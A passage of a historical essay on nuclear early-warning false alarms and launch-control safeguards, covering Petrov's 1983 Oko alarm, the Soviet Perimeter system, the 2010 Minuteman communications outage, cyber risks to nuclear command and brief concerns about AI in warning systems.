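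The best reply to these critics is that a false warning had to appear on two different kinds of sensor. Suppose satellites and radars each gave a false indication of attack five times a year, for ten minutes each time. If the errors were independent, the two would overlap only about once in a thousand years. But a shared computer could make both appear to show an attack at once, for example if a simulation were fed into NORAD's system. The protection therefore depended on the direct lines from the sensors to the other command posts, and on officers having enough time to check the data from those lines.

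There is also good evidence that NORAD learned from its mistakes. It launched fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980. GAO considered both kinds of failure preventable, and the repairs dealt with the specific weaknesses behind them. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures. This record counts against the idea that every serious fault will eventually cause a serious accident. It is weaker evidence about how warning systems would perform in a crisis, because the United States and the Soviet Union never tested theirs while both were on high alert.

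The most important weakness in the senators' argument is that there may be little time to catch an error. People could correct the computers in 1979 and 1980 because no one had to decide at once whether to launch missiles. Blair thought that plans to launch while under attack, which became part of American strategy in the late 1970s, weakened the safeguard of waiting for an attack to be confirmed. Wright estimates that a president might have about ten minutes to decide. The officers on duty on June 3 recognized the error well within that time, but a more convincing false warning could have taken most of it.

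In 1987, Borning was already worried about data fusion, in which programs combine data from many sources into a single picture. He observed that computers, including the artificial intelligence systems of the time, lacked common sense and usually gave no sign when they reached the limits of their abilities. As the amount of data grew, people would have less time to check the results.

The same concern applies to newer uses of AI in nuclear warning, even if a person still makes the final decision. In June 1980, people were in control throughout and could see that the sensors had detected nothing, but they twice followed procedures that sent bomber crews to their aircraft. It helped that the false numbers looked strange. An AI system could turn bad data into a detailed and believable account of an attack, and calling NORAD might not help if the officers there saw the same account and could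 not explain how the system had produced it. Officers would still need sensor data that had not passed through the AI, and a procedure that let them reject its assessment without raising the alert.

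## The Soviet false warning of 1983 and the Perimeter launch system

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, commanded a post that handled only satellite data, and the satellites were the source of the alarm. During the false alarms of June 1980, by contrast, American officers had been able to compare NORAD's analysis with data straight from some of the sensors, as the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig explains in *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

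### How the satellites looked for missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye." *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimeters across and an infrared sensor that detected a missile's hot exhaust. Smaller telescopes probably gave the operators a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. The satellites sent their images to the Serpukhov-15 control station, about 70 kilometers southwest of Moscow, where computers analyzed them.

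Oko's satellites watched the American missile fields from the side, across the edge of the planet, because they could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface. From that angle, a rising missile would appear against black space. Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that carried it nearly 40,000 kilometers up and back twice a day. It had the right view for about six hours a day, so the system needed at least four satellites to keep watch around the clock. The designers planned for as many as nine, partly to make it less likely that sunlight would blind every satellite on watch at once.

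The view from the side also reduced false alarms. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like missile exhaust, but near the edge of the Earth it passes through a lot of air before reaching the satellite. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, believe that the sensors worked at infrared wavelengths of 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Carbon dioxide in the air absorbs sunlight at both wavelengths, and water vapor absorbs it at 2.7 micrometers. Missile exhaust consists mainly of the same two gases, but it is hot and shines brightly at these wavelengths.

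The air also hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometers at the shorter wavelength or 30 at the longer. The designers gave up seeing roughly the first minute of a missile's flight to get fewer false alarms.

Oko had a poor record when the military put it on combat duty in 1982. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite also carried a package that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, even when operators might have restored contact. Engineers removed these packages in 1983, but by then the packages had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites.

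### Five launches

Podvig (2025) gives a careful account of the alarm in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, but warns that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available. Most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

The computer first reported one launch. Within a few minutes it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack." Forden and colleagues put the total at five. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But the operators who watched the satellite's pictures could not see any missiles, and Petrov told the next command center that he considered the alarm false.

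Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that Soviet ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The radars could detect a missile only during about the last 15 minutes of its flight. Petrov told the news agency TASS that he had reported the alarm as false after two minutes. At that point the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack, so the lack of a radar detection cannot have helped him much in judging the alarm.

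The small number of missiles was better evidence, but it did not rule out an attack either. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine missile. Forden and colleagues argue that a single missile on that path could have been meant to explode high above the radars and blind them before a larger attack. By the same logic, five missiles could have been the start of a larger attack. The missing exhaust plumes mattered more because they bore directly on whether there were any missiles.

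### What Petrov could and could not do

*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian research organization PIR Center, points out that Petrov had no power to launch anything, although newspapers later called him the man at the red button. Petrov told an interviewer that his post had a button under a sealed metal cap, but that no wires were connected to it. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general whom PIR Center consulted, said there had never been a button.

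Petrov's interviews also differ on more important points. In some he said that the rules forbade him to use what the visual operators told him, and in others that their reports helped him decide. He gave various reasons for leaving the service, including his wife's health and a logbook he had not filled in on time. PIR Center says he actually left because he had revealed the incident without permission, but it cites no document to support this. Its article is openly hostile to the Western accounts, so its claims about his motives deserve caution. The article's description of his limited authority matches Podvig's.

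The sources disagree about Petrov's duties. Forden and colleagues write that his center had to validate satellite warnings before passing them on. According to PIR Center, his duty was only to report the alarm, and a higher center would check it against other sensors. Lata added that the Oko satellite system was still being tested and was not yet connected to the decision system, although Podvig says the military formally accepted it in December 1982.

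It is also unclear how far the alarm traveled. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, says it reached the early-warning command post but never became a warning to higher command posts. Podvig thinks the computer sent it automatically all the way to the General Staff, the Soviet military's central command. If so, Petrov gave officers who had already received the alarm a reason to disbelieve it, rather than keeping it from them.

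By Podvig's account, a report from the satellites had to pass through these stages before anyone could launch a missile:

| Stage | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| Satellite control station | Petrov's crew assessed the computer's alarm |
| Early-warning army | Its command post added its own assessment |
| Air Defense Forces | Their main command center passed any warning to the General Staff |
| General Staff | The duty officer validated the warning and called the country's leaders |
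| National leaders | They agreed to send a "preliminary command" |
| General Staff | Officers waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| National leaders | They decided whether to order a launch |

The preliminary command made the launch network physically able to carry out a launch order, which it could not do in peacetime. The command did not itself launch anything. It resembled Minuteman's enable switch, but it covered the whole force and needed the approval of the national leaders. These leaders probably included the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

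Soviet planners considered launch-on-warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They had no radars near the United States comparable to the American ones in Greenland and Alaska, so they would have had very little time to confirm an attack. They decided to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the early 1980s they began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but this plan also required that the first warheads explode before launch. Podvig therefore argues that even if everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent the preliminary command.

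This is a strong argument about procedure, but Podvig also says that the equipment allowed the leaders to launch on warning alone. It was their policy not to, and nobody knows whether they would have kept to it if their own officers had reported incoming missiles. Bruce Blair thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig knows of no sign that the General Staff was considering a response in 1983. Petrov's judgment made a mistake less likely, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond the evidence.

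Earlier alarms support Podvig's view that Soviet officers did not trust their equipment. On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar site in eastern Siberia ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. That July, the same site reported a Chinese test missile as a threat because programmers had simplified the shape of the border to save computer memory. The program corrected itself after 25 seconds.

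In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one center obeyed. The other crews were right to doubt the order, but their inaction exposed a weakness in the "always" half of the always/never problem, the need for forces to respond whenever a valid order arrives.

### Sunlight off high clouds

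A commission that reported to the defense minister found that Oko's software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. In his 2002 history, Podvig also attributes the false warning to software that could not handle reflected sunlight.

Forden and colleagues tried to explain how this had happened despite the side view. They calculated that when the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but when the sun is very low and directly ahead, they can reflect it toward the viewer, as a lake does at sunset. Any high clouds would also have been above most of the air that was supposed to absorb the sunlight. As sunlight reflected off one cloud after another, the computer would have counted more launches.

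The paper calls this a guess. The date fits, because the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up this way near the autumn equinox, but the paper includes no record of high clouds over Malmstrom that day.

A fault like this is hard to find by testing. The telescope, the sensor and the computer could all have worked as designed while the program gave the wrong result for an unusual scene. This may be why Petrov's crew found no malfunction.

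The repairs included hardware and software changes to filter out such reflections. From 1984, the Soviet Union also kept a satellite in a fixed position above the Atlantic, where it could watch the same missile fields from another direction. A reflection that reached one satellite was unlikely to reach the other at the same time.

Forden and colleagues connect this satellite to the false alarm, but the alarm cannot have been the only reason for the satellite. Podvig found that the Soviet Union had registered its position in 1981, two years before the alarm. A satellite there could also watch all day, which helped to cover gaps when other satellites failed.

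By January 1995, the satellites could help dispel a false alarm. Western analysts believe the satellites showed Russian leaders that no missiles had left the American fields while the radars were tracking the Norwegian rocket. The satellites could not rule out a submarine launch. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the terminal in his "nuclear suitcase" during the alarm. Podvig doubts this and cites some evidence that Yeltsin only saw a demonstration of the terminal the day after the alarm.

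### Launch orders by rocket

The policy of waiting for explosions was risky because the first ones might kill the people who had to order the response. To reduce this risk, the Soviet Union built backup command posts and several kinds of communication link. One link was Perimeter, a system of rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, these rockets would send the launch order directly to the missiles in their silos.

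On November 13, 1984, a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test range, and about forty minutes later an R-36M intercontinental missile launched on its signal from a silo in Kazakhstan. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that Western spy satellites observed the launch, which seemed unremarkable at the time. A forty-minute gap would have been far too long for launching before an American attack arrived, but acceptable for a system meant to work after the attack.

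The command rockets bypassed every headquarters between the top command and the silos. This made the order much harder for an attacker to stop, but it also removed people who might have questioned it. An immediate Minuteman launch needed votes from two crews, whereas a missile that received its order from a command rocket could launch without even its own crew's agreement.

By Podvig's account, several things had to happen before a launch order could leave a reserve command post without the leaders:

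- The leaders had already sent the preliminary command, which gave the post conditional authority to launch.
- There was confirmation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
- The post had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post.
- The operators of the post issued the order.

The designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch, across the whole command system, no more likely than a catastrophic collision between the Earth and a large asteroid. The Fletcher committee's objection to Minuteman's tiny calculated probabilities also applies to this target.

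### Did people stay in the decision?

Perimeter is often confused with the "Dead Hand," a machine that would retaliate by itself. Nikita Khrushchev had said as early as 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically," and some Soviet officials later wanted to build such a system. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig (2006) published a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system." The top command would switch it on in a crisis and notify the enemy.

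The document is good evidence that no such machine existed in 1985, because Belyakov is unlikely to have complained that the country lacked something it already had. He was also writing after the 1984 test, so Perimeter cannot have been the automatic system he wanted. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the proposal never won enough support and that the command system never operated in this mode.

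Much of the apparent disagreement about Perimeter is about which people the system could leave out. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Podvig's 2006 article, Blair wrote that command rockets could launch almost the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention." Podvig replied that missiles could launch without their crews, but that this did not make the decision to retaliate automatic. David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed Soviet participants for his book *The Dead Hand*, describes duty officers in an underground bunker who would have made the final decision. A RAND analysis of how the United States and Russia might unintentionally start a nuclear war defines "Dead Hand" as an automated system that can launch without the national leaders.

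| Account | Who could be absent at the launch | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | The missile crews | Whoever sent up the command rockets |
| Hoffman | The national leaders | Duty officers in a bunker |
| RAND | The national leaders | An automated system |
| Podvig | The missile crews and the national leaders | Someone in the chain of command |
| Belyakov's proposal | Everyone, once the system was on | A machine |

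The evidence favors Podvig and Hoffman on the main point, that Perimeter as built kept people in the decision. There is much less evidence about how free those people were. Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the operators had. They might have acted as little more than a switch if their orders told them to launch once all the conditions were met. If they were free to refuse, they were a real safeguard, but they might not have retaliated after a genuine attack.

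Public accounts also leave unclear how anyone could have switched the system off. They do not settle whether the preliminary command expired, whether the leaders could cancel it, or whether a restored telephone line would have immediately removed the reserve post's authority. These details would matter most after a false alarm. If the leaders had sent the preliminary command, realized their mistake and then lost communications, the reserve post could still have held the earlier permission, much as the Minuteman silos of 1961 kept a launch vote after an inhibit command.

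### A reason to wait

Two Soviet participants, Valery Yarynich and his colleague Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, or in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads." WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their account from the magazine Wired. A leader who fears that an attack will destroy his ability to retaliate has a reason to fire at the first warning. If he knows that someone will be able to retaliate after his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

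This restraint would have been valuable in a crisis like the one in the fall of 1983. It did not depend on the United States knowing about Perimeter, but deterring an American attack on the Soviet leadership did. The Soviet Union did not try to explain its procedures to the Americans, so an American planner might still have believed that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation. Belyakov wanted to notify the enemy for this reason.

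Another reason Soviet leaders could wait, Podvig writes, is that they did not need most of their missiles to survive. According to one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who believed this was under little pressure to launch early, although he still needed a way to get an order to the surviving launchers.

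The same assurance might also have made leaders more willing to send the preliminary command. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending it was not especially high, because it was not a launch order. But the command removed one barrier to a launch and gave a reserve post conditional authority. Leaders who sent it as a precaution after a false warning could therefore have left only the remaining conditions to prevent a launch.

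Those conditions were not independent of each other. RAND uses simple fault trees to study three ways an accidental nuclear war might begin, one of which is the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack. A single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could meet both the explosion and loss-of-contact conditions, and so could a limited attack that the leaders had chosen not to answer.

Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have decided not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, if they thought it was an accident. A reserve crew that had lost contact with them would not have known of that decision and could not have told whether the leaders were waiting or dead. Replacing the crew with a machine would have removed the last people who might have doubted the equipment's readings, though they could have checked very little from a bunker with no working communication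 lines.

Perimeter is easiest to justify when leaders use the time it gives them to wait for good evidence of an attack before sending the preliminary command. It is most dangerous if they have already sent the command and then stop communicating for some reason other than an attack.

### What governments have promised

Russia's published doctrine has moved closer to launch-on-warning. According to Podvig, the 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" of a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies. In November 2024, Russia extended this to reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, because the geographical reasons for waiting have not changed. The doctrine permits but does not require a nuclear response. The word "reliable" leaves open how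 much of the checking a computer may do.

On November 16, 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty. It did not define human control or provide for inspections, and Russia was not a party to it.

In December 2024, Congress included a related policy in the annual defense law for fiscal year 2025. Under this policy, the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This is more specific than the Lima statement, but it is still a statement of policy and applies only to the United States.

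The difference would matter for a machine like the one Belyakov wanted. A government could argue that its leader had kept control of the decision by choosing to switch the machine on. But if the machine later sent the launch order by itself, the government would find it much harder to claim that people had taken positive action to carry out the launch.

Under either text, a program could still detect missiles, count them, judge whether the attack was real and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. Oko's computer would have met that standard in 1983, when it falsely reported five missiles.

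## Fifty missiles out of contact in 2010, and the launch network since

Fifty Minuteman missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming stopped sending readable reports for about 45 minutes on October 23, 2010, and their crews could not tell what the loss of contact meant. According to VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on released Air Force emails, reports and telephone transcripts, a lieutenant called a support center for help at nearly 2 a.m., said he had no idea what was happening, and then broke off the call.

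At 3:17 a.m. an officer woke a colonel to report a "black squadron," meaning that the base had lost contact with a squadron of 50 missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. He first assured the colonel that nothing had launched and nobody was dead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010), the other two squadrons at Warren remained fully operational.

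### One center out of turn

The squadron's five launch control centers still shared one buried cable network, as in the 1961 design. The centers regularly query the silos electronically to check their condition. Each center transmits in its own time slot, because messages sent at the same time on a shared line garble each other.

That night one center transmitted in the wrong slot. It "didn't wait to take its turn," said Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews saw only that their missiles were "down." Because this status reflected only the connection, they could not tell an intact silo from one that intruders had damaged.

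Minuteman's designers had prepared for the loss of four centers out of five. A destroyed center doesn't harm the others because it only leaves its time slots empty, but a center that transmits at the wrong time can cut off all five. Adding more centers to the same network would not prevent this.

John Noonan, a former missile officer at Warren, disputed the official view that the outage was minor. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he told a panel he had seen a single missile lose contact "maybe three or four times" in 300 day-long shifts. If he was watching ten missiles on each shift, each one lost contact about once in 750 to 1,000 days. At that rate, fifty separate failures would practically never happen together. Because the missiles shared a network, a single failure affected all fifty. Boeing had warned its fault-tree analysts about this kind of error in the 1960s.

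### What the crews could still do

The crews switched control of all 50 missiles to one center and isolated the faulty center. The designers had intended single-center control for wartime, but it also helped the crews recover from this peacetime fault. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who headed the command responsible for the missiles, said that normal contact returned after about 46 minutes, once the crews could shut down the faulty center. Three more centers soon rejoined the network.

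Until then they could not monitor the missiles, and VICE News says they could not have halted an unauthorized launch attempt either. A stop command would have had to travel over the jammed network. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) repeats early press reports that the silos' intrusion alarms were offline too. Those reports blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied.

Security forces checked the silos with television cameras and then inspected all 50 in person, which took several hours. A camera could show that a missile was still in its silo, but not whether someone had interfered with the electronics.

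The missiles could still have received a launch order by radio. The Air Force has aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles if an attack destroys the centers on the ground. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, explains that the ground centers normally send a continuous signal that blocks commands from these aircraft. The centers could not send that signal during the outage.

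This part of the system was fail-enabled, like the enable switch proposed in 1961. In a war, silence from all five centers would probably mean they had been destroyed, and the missiles would need to accept orders from someone else, but the silos could not distinguish destroyed centers from a jammed network.

### Was anyone in danger?

The Air Force said that the outage never endangered the public or risked an unauthorized launch, and that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected." The last claim depended on the radio link to the aircraft, as did Borja's main worry about the outage. If someone had copied the aircraft's launch command and broadcast it, the crews on the ground could not have blocked it.

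Bruce Blair thought outsiders might find a way into systems like this. His newspaper article *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat (2017), warns that the military routinely uses commercial hardware and software in critical networks, and that some of it could contain malware. VICE News lists other ways a launch might have been triggered during the outage, including by a disloyal crew, through a spliced cable or through the radio receivers at the silos.

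An intruder who jammed the network and got a signal to a missile would still have needed valid codes to launch it. Borja writes that arming, targeting and launching a missile requires many separate codes, and that the crews in the launch control centers do not have all of them. The president's authorization code reportedly exists only in physical form. Investigators found no sign of an intruder.

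The Air Force was therefore probably right that the outage did not bring a launch close. But "never any danger" is too strong, because one barrier was missing, and for 45 minutes the crews could not have seen whether anyone was trying to get past the others. The Pentagon official who told the Los Angeles Times that the outage was "not insignificant" but "not catastrophic" described it more fairly.

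It seems unlikely that officials would have mistaken the lost contact for an attack and launched missiles in response, a possibility that *The argument from cyberspace for eliminating nuclear weapons* (Borja and Ramana, 2018) raises. The other squadrons were working normally, and there is no report that any sensor had detected incoming missiles. During a crisis, though, officers might have found sabotage or the start of an attack easier to believe.

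President Obama ordered a review of whether hackers could break into the nuclear arsenal. The resulting 88-page report, *Red Domino*, was ready in December 2011 and is still classified, by the latest public accounts. Blair wrote that the review found Minuteman missiles vulnerable to a cyberattack that would keep them from launching. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who helped write the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean."

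Morris knew the report firsthand, and Blair may have been describing a weakness that Morris did not consider major. Outsiders cannot tell without the report's text. Even a review that found no weaknesses would be limited evidence of security, as Roger Schell had argued about penetration tests in the 1970s. The review also covered only the land-based missiles. According to Borja, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2013 that nobody had yet done a full cyber inspection of the rest of the nuclear arsenal.

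### A loose card and old advice

Investigators traced the fault to a circuit card in a computer at one launch control center. A maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours before the outage, and it had either worked loose through vibration or never been fully inserted. VICE News gives the gap as a sixteenth of an inch, while *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) gives an eighth.

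The Air Force had briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron before, on June 5, 1998, while workers were installing new circuit cards. It happened again on August 28. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reports that the same type of part had failed at two other control centers in the late 1990s.

A 1998 investigation recommended a better procedure for installing the cards and a study of possible hardware changes. According to Borja, the official report on the 2010 outage found that the Air Force had never followed some of this advice, which might have prevented or shortened the outage.

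In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on repairs. It updated the software, bought equipment to make sure that technicians inserted the cards fully, and added hardware to detect jamming on the line between the centers. The jamming detector was the most valuable change because it could reveal a center transmitting out of turn for any reason, including an unforeseen fault.

### The naval transmitter

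In *Hair-Trigger Nukes Risk Catastrophic Terrorism*, Blair (2003) also wrote that a Pentagon investigation had discovered an electronic back door into the naval communications network that carries orders to submarines. Hackers might have used it to take over a shore transmitter, such as the one at Cutler, Maine, and send a launch order to Trident missile submarines. The Navy then had to give the crews elaborate new instructions for checking orders. Blair wrote that crews would now reject an order they would previously have carried out at once.

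Blair (2007) repeated the claim four years later in *Primed and ready*, crediting the discovery to the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction, which reported to the Pentagon in 1992. His wording was also firmer than in 2003, when he wrote that hackers "might be able" to get in. He now wrote that they "could have" done so.

There is little public evidence for this. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, covers the declassified parts of the report and does not mention a naval back door. It confirms that the committee had to assess weaknesses in the nuclear command system and that it used red teams, which look for flaws as an opponent would. NTI also found at least one public statement that the Defense Department had taken steps to clarify its procedures for Emergency Action Messages,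 the coded messages that carry launch orders.

A clarification of procedures would fit Blair's account, but it could also have been a routine change unrelated to hackers. Blair did not explain how an intruder would have made the message look genuine. Someone who controls a transmitter can send a message, but the crew must still authenticate it. If crews would have obeyed a false order, either the intruder could also have obtained the codes or the authentication check was weaker than it should have been.

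Blair used the story in both articles to argue for taking missiles off high alert, so he had a reason to present it forcefully. He had been largely right about the zeros on Minuteman's enable panel, but he could quote manuals and a SAC history to support that claim. His claim about the transmitter is plausible but depends almost entirely on his word.

The committee had considered coded locks for all nuclear weapons at sea, and NTI says the Navy finished adding coded controls to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. After that, a false order would also have needed the right code to unlock the firing equipment. The committee also studied five versions of a device to destroy missiles after launch, an idea Sherman Frankel had proposed two years earlier. Little public information is available about what the committee recommended.

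### The case for old machines

VICE News found that the missiles' control equipment still included an IBM Series/1, a computer that had been obsolete elsewhere for more than thirty years. Some command centers used eight-inch floppy disks. *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (Jean, 2025) describes two-person crews at the base still working in August 2025 with equipment "old enough to be in a museum."

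Old equipment has two advantages for security. The missile network has no direct connection to the internet, so a remote hacker cannot simply log in, and the people who run the equipment know it well. Andrew Futter, who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons at the University of Leicester, feared that future officers would not understand their computers well enough to recognize a false report. He also thought that simple repairs, such as pushing a loose card back in, might become harder.

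The 2010 outage only partly supports his argument about familiarity. The repair was simple, but the officers on duty did not know what was wrong. The same kind of fault had occurred twice in 1998. Experience with an old machine helps only if an organization records the machine's faults and acts on those records.

Isolating a network from the internet does not always keep malware out. In 2008 a computer worm reached the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks, which had no direct connection to the internet. Officials thought an authorized user had probably plugged in an infected USB drive, and the Pentagon banned the drives for more than a year. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, also got into isolated computers, probably through a USB drive.

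These examples show that isolated networks are vulnerable to some attacks, but not that such attacks are easy. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that most nuclear states have some ability to get into an opponent's command networks, but he stresses how hard it is to gain remote access and keep control undetected. To cause a launch, an attacker would also have to get past the codes. Causing only confusion would be easier, since a badly seated card was enough to cut off contact with 50 missiles.

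### The end of the floppy disk

The best-known floppy disks were used in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, the successor to SACDIN, the message network for which Schell had demanded a security kernel. In 2016, according to VICE News, federal auditors put the system's maintenance costs at about $75 million a year, largely because replacement parts were hard to find. The Pentagon was already planning a $60 million overhaul.

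Generals had defended the disks by saying that nobody could hack them. Borja disagrees, but accepts that the disks make an attack harder. A floppy disk holds little data, so malicious code has few files to hide among. Computers also don't run programs automatically from a floppy disk, whereas they may from a USB drive or compact disc. But most malware is small enough to fit on a floppy disk, and criminals distributed the first known ransomware on floppy disks in 1989.

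The Air Force stopped using the disks in 2019, which eased the shortage of parts. But any modern replacement holds far more data, which gives malicious code more room to hide, so its security depends more on who can write to it and how carefully people check its contents.

Keeping the disks would not have kept the old system unchanged. An old machine may also seem safe mainly because nobody has recently looked for its faults. Borja cites military testers who examined decades-old networks widely believed to be safe from modern attacks. They found later additions that were not part of the original design or its security plan and could have given an attacker a way in.

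### What modernization may overlook

The United States plans to replace Minuteman with a new missile system, which Borja calls the Ground-Based Strategic Deterrent and which the Air Force now calls Sentinel. She examined the existing force to see which weaknesses a replacement might inherit or add. She used only public information and did not claim to have found a way to launch a missile. Her question was which qualities the Air Force puts first when it cannot have all of them:

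| Quality | Example from the Minuteman force |
|---|---|
| Availability | Orders can arrive by telephone, satellite or radio |
| Reliability | Crews run simulated launches on missiles in their silos |
| Safety | In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the ocean |
| Integrity | Crews do not have all the codes needed for a launch |
| Confidentiality | Details of possible cyber weaknesses are secret |
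| Maintainability | Planners schedule repairs weeks or months ahead |

Borja argues that availability usually takes priority. Maintenance crews, for example, already use switches and pins at the silo that physically prevent a launch. The Air Force could leave them in place every day, and no hacker could remove them from a distance. But someone would have to visit every silo before the missiles could launch, which would take minutes to hours. The Fletcher committee faced the same choice in 1961 when it considered putting an officer beside each missile.

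Keeping missiles constantly ready also makes software harder to maintain. Taking a missile off alert may mean giving its target to another missile, and planners usually arrange such changes about 45 days ahead. Commercial software can need a security update much sooner. If the Air Force builds more commercial parts into the launch network, known flaws could remain unpatched while the missiles wait for scheduled maintenance.

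Commercial parts also age faster than weapons. According to VICE News, the British navy installed a version of Windows XP on its missile submarines in about 2008, and Microsoft stopped providing security updates for it in 2014. The submarines reportedly have special safeguards. A part may also leave the factory with a hidden malicious feature, which Borja says is almost impossible to detect afterward. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that an Air Force command had not followed some procedures for preventing this, including in a program for missile-warning satellites.

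Those satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, record about 8,000 heat sources a year, of which only about 200 are missile launches. Crews examine about 22 a day and have less than five minutes to decide whether to report each one. Official documents from 2016 showed that nobody had completed penetration tests of the system. Borja considers the system a possible route into the missile force because false satellite data could persuade a president to order a launch, even if the missiles themselves were perfectly secure.

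New equipment can also fail without an attacker. In 2015 tests of terminals meant to carry nuclear orders by satellite, some emergency messages never arrived and others arrived corrupted. The program had relied on reliability predictions that turned out to be wrong.

Federal auditors at GAO made a broader criticism in October 2018. According to Borja and Ramana, GAO found that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development. Using fairly simple tools, the testers took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed. Some of the causes were basic, such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted messages. Many officials had assumed their systems were safe.

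Schell's teams had found similar weaknesses in the 1970s. But GAO's findings concerned weapons still in development, and are not evidence that anyone could take control of a Minuteman missile. GAO did not name the systems. Officials later confirmed that the study had included nuclear programs, but did not say which weaknesses, if any, testers had found in them. GAO also credited the Pentagon with several major steps toward better security.

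The auditors' most useful advice for a program like Sentinel was to design security in from the start, because adding it later costs more and works less well. Borja cites a survey of safety-critical software that found engineers introduce most errors during design but don't find them until later testing.

The new system's connections to other networks will matter as much as the quality of its software. In December 2016 the chair of the Air Force's scientific advisory board said future nuclear systems would be "network-connected." A Defense Science Board report two months later advised against networking new nuclear capabilities by default, because every connection gives an attacker another way in. It also called for a yearly test of the nuclear force against the most capable attackers. The 2010 outage suggests a simpler test that needs no attacker. Engineers could make one launch control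 center transmit out of turn and see whether the others can still reach their missiles.
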